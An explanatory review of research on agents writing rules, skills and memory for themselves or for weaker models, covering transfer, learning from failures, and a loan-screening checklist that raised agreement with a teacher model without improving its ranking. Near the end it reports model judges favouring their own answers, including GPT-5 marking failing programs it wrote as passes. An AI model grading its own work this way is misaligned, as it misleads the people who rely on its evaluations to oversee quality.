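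Ren and colleagues also tried two methods that let a model rewrite the whole cheat sheet. ProTeGi fixed 32 answers and spoiled 24, while GEPA fixed 16 and spoiled 28. But GEPA had kept the original sheet for three of the four tasks, so on those tasks GPT-4.1-mini just answered the same questions again with the same prompt. That alone improved 5 answers and made 16 worse. RFCR avoided most of this variation by keeping the old answer whenever no rule applied, so the comparison favors RFCR. ProTeGi's net gain of eight answers is not far below RFCR's 11, but ProTeGi spoiled many more answers.

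### How many rules a model can use

A model may also have trouble with a rule set because it is too large. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its products. Each model in the study wrote its own rules from its successes and failures, so the study measures how much advice a model can use, not whether advice transfers between models.

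After each practice run in AppWorld, the model wrote one to three short lessons. It then merged lessons that meant the same thing, and the system recorded how many lessons each rule came from. DeepSeek-V3.2 merged 290 lessons into 191 rules. It completed 79.8% of 168 test tasks without rules, 82.7% with 12 rules, 83.9% with 19, 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191.

The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% of the tasks without rules and 51.2% with all 199 of its own rules. It completed 55.4% when the system gave it only about 29 rules per task. These were a fixed core of rules, each backed by at least three lessons, plus a few from similar tasks. Selecting rules was also cheaper than using the full set, because it increased the text processed per task by about 5% rather than about 50%.

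The results with 29 rules and with 199 differed by only seven tasks. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences under about five tasks as noise, and they used the test tasks to pick the best setting for each model. It is also unclear why selection helped. The rules retrieved for tasks that improved were no more similar to the task than those retrieved for tasks that got worse, so the benefit may have come from reading fewer rules, regardless of which ones.

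A model's strength also doesn't fully predict how much advice it can use. GLM-5 scored 87.5% with and without its 72 rules, and Gemma-4-31B, which started at about 63%, gained about one point from its 87 rules. In a different agent system, though, GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern as DeepSeek, rising from 87.8% to 93.2% with 164 rules but only to 88.4% with 29. Every model had different rules, so gpt-oss-120b may have done worse with its full set because it had written more bad rules, not because it couldn't use so many. Testing gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek's rules would help distinguish these explanations.

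DeepSeek gained less from a shorter list of rules. When Jayaram and colleagues first asked for a small set of highly relevant rules, the model produced 12 that read well but raised its score by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set of 191. In the full set, 144 rules came from a single lesson, and summaries tend to drop such rules. Using all 191 rules increased the text processed per task by 78%.

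A rule can be wrong even when many lessons support it. One rule, drawn from several runs, was to keep requesting pages of an app's list until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the app's default was 5. When it received five items, it concluded that this was the last page, missed the rest, and failed a task it had passed without the rules. The researchers rewrote the rule by hand so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until it gets an empty page. The agent then passed the task, and its score on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. The system could not detect the error itself because it counted only how often a lesson came up.

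### Advice that a smaller model can carry out

A stronger teacher can fill a small student's memory with good advice that the student doesn't know how to follow. *Agent Memory Distillation* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) gives the example of a note to log in before starting a playlist, which is no use to a student that can't work out how to log in. When Qwen3-4B was given lessons drawn from GPT-5-mini's successful runs by a method called ReasoningBank, its score on AppWorld fell from 14.9% to 10.7%. Gemma 4 E4B's score rose from 24.4% to 30.4% with the same method, but fell with two others.

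Their own method splits the teacher's experience into three parts. A workflow is a plan in ordinary language that also mentions common mistakes. Subtask examples contain the teacher's code for one part of a task and its results. Function notes show how to call a particular tool, and the student gets them only when a call to that tool fails.

One task was to approve all the current month's payment requests and then withdraw the remaining balance to a card. Without help, the student also processed requests from other months. The workflow corrected this, but the student then got stuck comparing dates. A subtask example supplied working code for the dates, but the student then failed at the withdrawal. It finished the task after a function note showed it how to read the balance.

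With all three parts, Qwen3-4B's AppWorld score rose to 49.4%. Across four students, the average gain was 27.2 points on AppWorld, 11.2 on a function-calling test and 3.4 on a set of simulated conversations. Most of the AppWorld gain depended on the code. When Kim and colleagues replaced all the code with descriptions in words, Qwen3-4B reached only 26.2%. Retrieving five examples for each part of the task instead of one lowered its score from 49.4% to 33.3%.

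These gains may be larger than a student would get on new tasks. In the paper's formal description, the teacher builds the memory from the same tasks the student is later tested on. If the experiments followed that description, the student could sometimes find the teacher's solution to the task it was working on. That would help to explain how some students beat GPT-5-mini, which scored 50.0%. But the ReasoningBank lessons came from the same teacher runs, so access to those runs was not enough, and the student also needed the material in a form it could use.

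The strongest teacher was not always the best one. GPT-5.5 completed 91.1% of the AppWorld tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro 81.6%, but Qwen3-4B scored 49.4% with GPT-5-mini's memory, 47.0% with GPT-5.5's and 38.1% with DeepSeek's. The difference between the results with the two GPT memories is only about four tasks, but DeepSeek's larger shortfall is less likely to be chance. The larger Qwen3-8B consistently did better with stronger teachers, reaching 58.9% with GPT-5.5's memory.

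*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang et al., 2026) studied a similar problem with skills that people had already published online, such as Anthropic's instructions for editing spreadsheets. These skills helped strong models, but weaker models did worse with the skill than without it in six of eight tests. Lan and colleagues suspected that strong models filled in steps that the skill left out.

Their method runs both models on the same 20 training tasks and reduces each run to a sequence of labelled steps, such as preparing, doing the main work or checking the result. A program then scores the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Adding or removing a step scores 1, and replacing one scores between 0 and 1, depending on how different the labels are. The program finds the lowest possible total and divides it by the combined number of steps in the two runs, which gives a distance from 0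 to 1. In one published example, two runs of five steps each have a total of 4, so the distance is 0.4.

A model then lists the steps that the student skipped, did badly, added wrongly or took in a different order. In one spreadsheet task, GPT-4.1-mini stopped checking once the file had recalculated without errors, when it should have reopened the file and looked at the cells it had changed. The model groups similar errors across tasks and edits the skill, and the student tries the tasks again. After up to six rounds, the developer keeps the version of the skill that did best on 30 validation tasks.

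This is how often three student models succeeded on 200 held-out spreadsheet tasks. EvoSkill is an existing method that revises a skill using only the student's own failures.

| Student | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Skill Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 36.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 26.0% |

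Comparing the student with a stronger model seems to have helped GPT-4.1-mini a great deal, but for GPT-5.4-mini the advantage over EvoSkill was only three tasks. Acting more like the stronger model was also not enough to improve GPT-5.4-mini's score. The original skill reduced its distance from GPT-5.4 from 0.227 to 0.111 but lowered its score by 8.5 points, apparently because it copied most of the procedure but missed important steps.

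The edits also helped a model they weren't written for, and they helped on a related task. GPT-5.4 completed 67.5% of the spreadsheet tasks with the original skill, 76.5% with the version adapted for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the one adapted for GPT-5.4-mini. So spelling out a step can help even a strong model that usually performs it anyway. On a related set of questions about tables, the adapted skill raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 44.4% to 69.2% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 75.6% to 77.6%. The method needs a strong model that can solve the training tasks, and Lan and colleagues caution that written steps are unlikely to help when the student lacks the underlying ability.

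### When the weaker model writes the rules

Stronger models usually write better rules for others. In *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026), three models each wrote skills and used one another's, and all three got their best average results with the skills Qwen3.7-Plus wrote. *Work2Skill* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on 64 computer tasks, giving each model its own skills and the other's. Both models did better with GPT-5.5's skills, but Qwen3.5-9B remained well behind GPT-5.5 whichever skills it used.

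A larger grid of results shows more exceptions. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, had models develop skills from their own successes and failures, then swapped the skills between models. These are the average scores on spreadsheet tasks:

| Model using the skill | No skill | Skill by Qwen-3.5-4B | Skill by Qwen-3.6-27B | Skill by Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% | 23.0% |
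| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 63.4% | 76.6% |

The 27-billion-weight Qwen model wrote the best skill for every model except Gemini. Qwen-3.5-9B scored 33.6% with a skill it had developed itself and 17 points more with the larger model's skill. The smallest model's skill cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. It contained workarounds for the small model's difficulties, such as keeping Python commands to a single line, which stopped Gemini from writing the longer scripts it could handle. It also prescribed extra checks that sometimes used up all of Gemini's allowed steps.

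On research-level maths problems, Gemma-4-31B scored 33.9% without a skill, 56.7% with one it wrote itself and 73.1% with one written by the much smaller Qwen-3.5-4B. In a test that required searching long documents, Qwen-3.5-4B's skill lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model had found a useful search procedure but couldn't follow it reliably, because it tended to lose track of the instructions in long documents. Tang and colleagues conclude that discovering a procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities.

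In one experiment on writing short dramas, a strong model did better with a weaker model's rules than with its own. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, reduced professional scripts to brief outlines and had a model rewrite the episodes from the outlines. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each attempt with the original and described the differences, which the model that wrote the attempt then used to revise its rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 each built a set of rules this way from the same five series.

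Opus then wrote 385 episodes of six other series with no rules, with its own rules and with Sonnet's. Important objects played an active part in 56% of the episodes with no rules, 60% with Opus's rules and 73% with Sonnet's. In the same order, there were 2.59, 3.17 and 3.64 conflicts per thousand words. Opus did better with Sonnet's rules than with its own on five of the six measures for which the researchers had a preferred direction. The exception was how often an episode stopped in mid-action, which was 73% with Opus's rules and 68% with Sonnet's, a difference that could be due to chance.

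This seems to be because models mostly write rules about their own mistakes. Sonnet often got the basics wrong and revised each of its rule cards a median of 19 times, compared with 4 for Opus. It also wrote about five times as many rules with numerical limits for the same amount of text, while Opus wrote more about particular genres. Opus's own rules worked well for one of its weak points, ending an episode in mid-action. Opus apparently made too few basic mistakes to write many rules about them, but still enough to benefit from Sonnet's.

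Li and colleagues suggest using cheaper models to find basic rules for stronger ones. The evidence is narrow, since each set of rules came from a single training run. It is also mixed, since a third model, Kimi K2.6, did better with its own rules on some measures and with Sonnet's on others. The measures also give higher scores for more of certain features, with no upper limit. With Sonnet's rules, Opus opened 79% of its episodes with immediate conflict, compared with 59% in the professional scripts. Human readers preferred scripts written with rules to scripts written without them in 49 of 75 comparisons, but they didn't compare Opus's scripts under the two sets of rules.

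## Whether the rules help on new tasks

A rule can fix the failure it came from without helping on other tasks. Suppose the student model adds 3 litres and 250 millilitres and answers 253 litres. The rule "Check the units before adding" would correct the answer to 3.25 litres, but so would "The tank holds 3.25 litres." Because both rules fix the original failure, the student has to be tested on held-out tasks to show which one helps more generally.

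Models that learn from demonstrations can do much worse when a task changes. In *ICLWorld* (2026), weaker models that had watched a video of a computer task completed it 84.6% of the time when it was unchanged, but only 46.2% of the time when the details were different. The strongest models stayed above 85% in both cases.

### Learning from failures alone

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents can draw general lessons from failures with no other help. Ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, began with no lessons and wrote their own as they went. They stored these lessons in one of three ways. ReasoningBank keeps separate notes and looks up the relevant ones for each task. SkillOpt keeps editing a single skill. Evo-Harness keeps both general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task.

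The agents worked in ALFWorld's simulated households, in the WebShop store, on working websites such as a forum, and in a test of customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Each model practised on tasks that it had failed in all three earlier attempts. A program passed only the failed runs to the model for reflection, without scores, correct answers or any indication that the runs had failed.

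To measure repair, the researchers let the agent retry each failed task with its updated lessons. On the websites, between 3.5% and 15.4% of retries succeeded, depending on the model and site. Some of these may be luck, since an agent that fails a task four times can still pass on the fifth. To measure generalisation, they froze the lessons and gave the agent held-out tasks. These are some of the results, as percentages of tasks completed on the websites and average scores out of 100 in WebShop:

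| Model and storage method | Environment | Before any lessons | After the last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | Forum | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | Forum | 55.6 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | Shop administration | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

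On the websites, most combinations of model and site ended at or below their starting score. The forum had only 27 held-out tasks, so the larger Qwen model's drop there was two tasks and the small model's was five. Qwen3.5-27B gained more than ten points in WebShop, but most other combinations there changed little or got worse. Three models went through 800 household tasks they had previously failed, but their held-out scores did not keep rising with the extra practice.

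SkillOpt's scores fluctuated less than those of the other two methods, possibly because its program accepts an edit only if the edit raises the score on separate validation tasks.

The agents learned under harder conditions than most of those described so far. They had no stronger teacher or correct answers to learn from, and they practised on the tasks they found hardest, which may have had little in common with the held-out tasks.

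### Four kinds of error in the lessons

Three reviewers compared the lessons with the failed runs behind them. The table shows how many updates contained each kind of error, as a range across environments and storage methods. One update can contain several errors.

| Error | What the model does | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | Recommends a step that contributed to the failure | 28–44% | 20–32% |
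| Misattribution | Overlooks the real cause or blames something else | 31–53% | 25–39% |
| Lost conditions | Drops a condition, or turns a guess into a certainty | 24–35% | 20–26% |
| Harmful guidance | Gives an unsupported instruction that can cause new failures | 33–43% | 23–27% |

In one example of false success, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps checking ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps looking for the lamp. In the lesson from this run, the model praised the search for finishing one kind of container before starting another. The setup probably encouraged this error, because the model wasn't told that the run had failed.

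In one case of misattribution, an agent had to open a shopping category called "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" but opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" and decided that this was close enough. The lesson was to confirm the current page by reading its navigation links and filters, but the agent had already done that and failed because it accepted a similar name.

In WebShop, an agent on a results page must click "Back to Search" before starting a new search. One agent forgot, got an error and correctly worked out why. But in the lesson it wrote, it left out the condition about starting a new search and instructed agents to always click back from a results page, so an agent following the lesson could never open a product.

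In the example of harmful guidance, the model concluded from one failed phone-support conversation that an agent should hand a customer over to a human after three explanations have failed. In two later conversations, the agent followed this advice when it still had several repairs to try. In one of them, the agent itself had confused the customer by presenting the names of internal diagnostic functions as menu items on the phone. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun these conversations without the advice, so the agent might have failed anyway.

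GPT-5.6 Sol used only Evo-Harness. With that method, its error rates were lower than Qwen3.5-27B's in 10 of 12 comparisons, but about a quarter of its updates still contained harmful guidance.

### Correct lessons that did not transfer

Zhao and colleagues tested five combinations of model, storage method and environment using only the lessons that people had checked and found correct. Repair of the original tasks improved slightly in all five, but in four the final score on held-out tasks was no higher than with no lessons at all.

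The researchers' explanation is that the correct lessons were still tied to particular steps and conditions in the original task. For example, a note that the statue was on the first shelf can be true but useless in another house.

*From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) reports a similar result. Rules learned from step-by-step records of failures did 3.75 points better than rules learned from summaries, but 1.88 points worse than a fixed prompt. When the researchers checked 32 of the rules by hand, only seven were usable strategies that the evidence supported. Nine were plausible but too generic, and the other 16 were shortcuts, or were wrong or malformed.

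Rules drawn from failures can generalise, though. *RIMRULE* derived 72 rules for ToolHop and 151 for a function-calling benchmark from Llama 3.2's failures. The rules raised the model's accuracy both on ordinary test tasks and on a separate set chosen to differ from the practice tasks. Merging and pruning them raised accuracy further on both, though by less on the unfamiliar tasks. This method had correct runs to compare with the failures, which Zhao's agents lacked. This may explain the different results, although the models and tasks also differed.

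### Why successes taught more than feedback

Zhao and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B extra help in several versions of the experiment. In one, it still learned only from failures but saw the official scores and checks, which in customer service tasks could include the actions it should have taken. In another, it could return to a failed task for ten more turns to find out what had gone wrong. Both kinds of help raised held-out scores modestly. Learning from successful runs raised them more, even without seeing any scores during learning.

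A failed run rules out one way of doing a task but leaves many others open, and feedback narrows them down. Feedback that an order still has the wrong address, for example, identifies the error, but the model must still work out the steps to fix it and turn them into a rule that applies to other orders. A successful run contains a full sequence of steps that worked, so the model only has to pick out the parts worth reusing.

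The comparison is not entirely fair to failures, because the two sets of runs also differed in task difficulty. The successful runs came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, while the failures came from tasks it had never solved. Agents that learned from a random mixture of tasks also improved, but generally by less than those that learned only from successes.

Rules about what to avoid also did poorly in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). The paper's system keeps records of past runs and can use them to write new guidance for each task. It turns successful runs into either a plan or a set of useful action patterns, and failed runs into avoidance rules, such as not to heat an object before picking it up. It can also show the agent the old runs directly.

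With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the best fixed policy was to always write a plan in ALFWorld and to always write action patterns in WebShop. Always writing avoidance rules was never the best policy. The system did better still when it chose a type of guidance for each task based on past results. Across nine combinations of model and environment, it chose avoidance rules for 14% to 29% of tasks, partly because it starts by trying every option in turn. Avoidance rules may therefore suit some tasks, but these results give little reason to rely on them alone.

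### Skills written before any attempt

A model that writes its advice before attempting a task can't misread a failure, but it also has no evidence that the advice works. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of advice on 87 tasks from fields including science, finance and cybersecurity. In one session, a model read the task, looked at the files and wrote advice, called skills, without solving the task. It then attempted the task with those skills in a fresh session. For comparison, the model also attempted each task without skills and with curated skills, which people had selected from existing expert material.

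| Agent program and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The self-written skills were not based on failures, so the drop is weak evidence about rules that come from failure analysis.

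It is also hard to say how much of the drop came from bad advice. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the model never opened the skills. An unopened skill should leave the score unchanged, so those runs don't explain the drop. On one Claude Code task, the model spent the whole run writing the skill.

Some of the advice was harmful when the model did use it. One skill listed a 3D scan's units as millimetres and included a script to convert them, so the calculated mass was off by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The harm in this example is less clear because the researchers later changed the automatic check to accept the millimetre reading too. One of the clearest successes came from a task-specific skill, which the model had written after inspecting the task's files and which named the exact components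 to repair.

The gains from curated skills probably overstate how much good written advice helps on an ordinary task. The researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and a skill can contain working code as well as instructions. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) separated instructions from code on 12 kinds of financial task. Averaged over eight models, curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points out of 100 and self-written ones by 0.5. The written documents alone, which are the fairer comparison for a set of written rules, added 5.6 points, while the software tools alone added 19.5.

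### Concrete steps and general advice

Negative transfer often happens when two tasks look similar but require different actions. Instructions for heating a substance and for cooling it use almost the same words, so a program that looks up past experience by similarity can easily retrieve experience from the wrong task. If it retrieves exact steps, the agent may simply carry them out.

*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks. On tasks about finding a living thing, an agent called Hermes copied a concrete procedure from a similar-looking task with a different goal. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent with no memory solved the task.

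Zhu and colleagues conclude that concrete procedures are both highly transferable and dangerous because an agent can execute them. They describe abstract advice as "safer but weaker". DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 90.4 over all the ScienceWorld tasks with ReasoningBank's general advice, 55.8 with Hermes and 80.6 with no memory.

Their own system, STRATA, keeps concrete procedures but adds warnings. When it retrieves a procedure for heating something, it also retrieves the one for cooling and tells the agent not to confuse them. On ScienceWorld, STRATA scored 96.7 with these warnings and 78.7 without them, and the lower score was about the same as with no memory at all. On ALFWorld, it scored 98.6 with the warnings and 89.5 without them. But the ScienceWorld test had only 23 tasks, and the program recognised only heat and cool, and create and delete, as opposites.

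Abstract advice did better than concrete records when the new tasks were less similar to the old ones. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini attempt six sets of programming tasks using memories drawn only from other sets. Without memories, it succeeded on 52.3% of tasks on average. This rose to 53.4% with raw records of past commands, 53.8% with extracted sequences of steps, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with general insights.

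In one published example, the agent followed commands from a house-price prediction task too literally and ran into errors. In another, it succeeded with help from an insight about reading the evaluation requirements first and adapting to changes in software libraries.

The four formats differ in other ways besides how general they are, so Kim and colleagues also compared insights with one another. A model tried to guess which task each insight had come from. On three sets of tasks, insights whose source the model guessed correctly led to an average score of 52.3%, and the others led to 53.4%. This supports the idea that general insights transfer better, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

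General advice can also mislead the agent. Advice to verify its work sometimes made the agent overconfident after a superficial check, so it missed task requirements. It also overcomplicated tasks by following familiar good practices when the tasks called for something else.

The two sets of results are compatible if concrete experience works best on closely related tasks and general advice works best on more distant ones. Zhu's agents reused experience within one environment, where the same steps often still work, whereas Kim's agents applied it across different kinds of programming. Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Within a single environment, their agents averaged 53.5% with stored past runs and 49.0% with stored rules and summaries. None of these experiments varied only the similarity between old and new tasks, so the explanation remains untested.

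### Features of rules that generalised

Experiments have directly tested some features of rules, including whether they are correct. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, one with a correct rule and one with a wrong rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. So correct rules from a stronger model can help a weaker one, even though correctness was not enough for Zhao's agents.

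Comparing STRATA's results with and without warnings directly tests whether it helps to tell the agent which similar cases to keep apart. Kim's comparison of insights tested the effect of generality and found a much smaller effect. Zhao's experiments tested learning from successes, but the difference in task difficulty weakens that result.

Wang and colleagues also compared discarding guidance after the task it was written for with storing it for later tasks. Discarding it worked better in all four comparisons. In ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of tasks when the system discarded the guidance and 26.7% when the system stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

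Other features are inferred by comparing guidance that worked with guidance that didn't. In SkillsBench, compact and standard-length skills raised success rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than tasks with fewer. But different tasks had different skills, so the longer skills may have helped less because their tasks were harder.

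The skills behind the ten largest gains tended to supply details a model could not easily work out, such as required file formats, reliable data sources and tested settings. This pattern comes from reading the successful runs, not from rerunning the tasks without those details.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the cases in which a memory turned a failure into a success. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from reusing a particular algorithm. Most came from working habits, such as inspecting the files before editing them, making small changes and testing the result before submitting it.

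## Guidelines that no available test can confirm

A lender uses a language model to screen loan applicants' bank statements. The model's instructions listed several factors as "NOT predictive (do not penalize)", including fees for bounced payments. Pawelek, in *Distillation by Prompt*, traces this rule to an analysis of 45,983 past loans, in which these fees had almost no correlation with whether a loan was unprofitable (−0.016).

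This rule has been verified in some senses but not others. It is true that bounced payments alone gave the lender almost no information. But following the rule doesn't seem to have helped, because models treated it as a reason to ignore the fees even when there were other warning signs. The rule may also not hold outside the cases tested, since the analysis covered only people who had received loans and the model screens everyone who applies. Two newer models followed the rule, but an older one didn't.

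Most of the tests described so far measure whether a rule helps on average, not whether the student follows it. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests the latter by giving small models unusual instructions, such as classifying the sentiment of a text and then giving the opposite answer. A student that is good at the task may still not follow the instruction. The other questions, including whether the rule helps, can only be tested against a trustworthy outcome, which many tasks don't have.

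### Where the outcome is missing

Sometimes the outcome can be observed, but only months later. Pawelek's analysis left out accounts less than 180 days old, so a lender that changes a rule in January would learn little about its effect before July.

Other outcomes are never observed. A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a court deciding on bail can observe reoffending only among the defendants it releases. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that it makes a new way of making decisions hard to evaluate, because the data come from the old way. A rule can also prevent the collection of evidence needed to test it. If a lender starts rejecting everyone who already borrows from five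 other lenders, it will never see such a person repay.

People can also disagree about whether writing has improved. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), readers scored Korean essays by students and by language models. The models' essays got higher totals because they scored better on formal features and organisation. The students did at least as well on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly on those criteria. A rule that raised the total score might not improve the writing, and these readers might not agree on whether it did.

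### When the teacher marks its own advice

Without an outcome to check against, developers often ask a strong model to score the student's answers. If the same model wrote the rules, the scores can rise whether or not the rules are right. Suppose it wrote a mistaken rule that advice about a headache should always list every possible cause. The student's answers get longer, and the model gives them higher marks because it scores by the same mistaken standard. Testing on more questions would make the average score more precise but would not reveal the mistake.

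Models favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models did this, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was about the same when the judges had no scoring criteria, and slightly weaker when they could see the names. The judges therefore seem to favour a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than a name. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment shows that the judges disagree but not which are right.

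A student model can pick up its teacher's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured students trained on text from particular models. The score was 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a more distantly related model had. Written rules might pass on preferences in the same way, though the experiment used training data, not rules.

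Precise criteria don't remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether programs passed tests that a computer could run. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as a pass if GPT-5 had written the program. GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right, so this ratio probably comes from a small number of errors. The ratio was below 2 for nine of the 12 judges.

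### A checklist that doubled agreement

Pawelek's study, from August 2026, shows that agreeing with a teacher can be very different from succeeding at the task. The lender offers loans of about $650. Its model reads between 50 and 750 bank transactions per applicant and gives a score from 0 to 10. The teacher was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which runs on Anthropic's computers. The student was a Gemma model that the lender could run on its own machines to keep customers' financial data in-house.

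Both models scored the same applicants with the same instructions. Where their scores differed by more than two points, Pawelek looked for patterns that appeared in the teacher's output but not the student's. These became a checklist of five things for the student to examine before giving any score above 5. The checklist included whether deposits came from an employer or from other lenders, and whether the applicant was gambling. The method needs no record of what happened to the applicants, because it treats any large disagreement with the teacher as the student's failure.

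Pawelek then compared the scores with the lender's actual decisions, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Across all pairs of one applicant who got a loan and one who didn't, the AUC is the share in which the model gave the higher score to the one who got the loan, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a teacher gives scores of 6 and 3 to two applicants who got loans, and 4, 3 and 1 to three who didn't. Pairing each applicant who got a loan with each who didn't gives six pairs. The teacher orders four correctly and one wrongly, and one is a tie, which counts as half, so its AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Suppose a student gives everyone three points more. It never agrees with the teacher on a score, but it puts the applicants in the same order, so its AUC is also 0.75. Telling the student to subtract three points would raise agreement from 0%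 to 100% without making it any better at distinguishing applicants who got loans from those who didn't.

Something similar seems to have happened in the real test, which covered 140 applicants, 37 of whom got loans:

| Model | Same score as teacher | Within 2 points | Average difference from teacher | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, original instructions | 25% | 74% | +1.36 | 0.743 |
| Student with checklist | 50% | 91% | −0.34 | 0.708 |
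| Teacher | – | – | – | 0.742 |

Even without the checklist, the student ranked the applicants as well as the teacher did. The checklist doubled exact agreement, but the AUC fell slightly, a change indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.102 to +0.033). The checklist may have improved the ranking a little, but by far less than the agreement figures suggest. The student may have detected the same patterns as the teacher and scored them more generously, rather than missing patterns as Pawelek first thought.

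The higher agreement is still useful. The lender had set its approval thresholds and alerts to suit the teacher's scores, and a student that uses the same scale can replace the teacher without anyone resetting those thresholds and alerts.

The lender's decisions are an imperfect standard too. They show what human underwriters did, not who would have repaid, and the underwriters could see credit scores and employment checks that the models couldn't. Some applicants without loans had also changed their minds. A rule could lower the student's AUC even if it made the student better than the underwriters at predicting repayment.

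One item on the checklist caps the score at 3 for anyone with five or more current lenders. In the lender's own records, however, customers with more recent payday loans were slightly less likely to be unprofitable (a correlation of −0.148). The rule could still be right, because the correlation is based on the number of loans rather than lenders, and the underwriters may have accepted heavy borrowers only when the rest of the application was strong. The existing records can't settle the question, because the heavy borrowers who were turned down have no repayment history with the lender.

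### A true statistic that made a bad rule

The rule about bounced payments was in the original instructions, which both the teacher and the student read. Comparing the two models could not expose a mistake they shared, and Pawelek reports that the mistake went unnoticed for months.

The lender had measured each factor separately, then written the results as unconditional rules. But a factor that predicts nothing by itself can still matter in combination with others. Bounced payments are common among people who apply for such loans, so they may be a weak signal for most applicants but a strong one for an applicant whose wages have just stopped. The model was also instructed to centre its scores on 6 or 7 because about 60% of loans were profitable. That figure came from loans the lender had made, but the model was scoring all applicants, fewer than 30% of whom got a loan.

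Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed neither instruction. It gave its most serious warning to accounts with almost no money, which it had been instructed not to penalise, and its scores centred on about 3. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, followed both. When Pawelek reworded the rules to state only that each factor had no predictive value by itself, serious warnings rose from 10 to 26 for Sonnet 5 and from 17 to 27 for GLM-5.2. They went from 123 to 124 for Sonnet 4.6, though its total isn't comparable because the sample may have been larger.

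These counts show that the wording changed what the newer models did, but not that the extra warnings were correct. Pawelek also reports that, after the change, a larger share of the models' reversals were justified, but the numbers are tiny: 4 of 9, up from 6 of 24, for Sonnet 5, and 2 of 4, up from 5 of 21, for GLM-5.2. The study gives no AUC for either model with the original wording, so it is unclear how much the bad rules hurt performance.

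Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, a guide for developers, describes the same behaviour in code review. If a developer tells Sonnet 5 to report only serious problems, it may find smaller bugs and leave them out, where earlier models would have mentioned some of them. The developer then sees fewer bugs reported and may conclude that the new model is worse at finding them.

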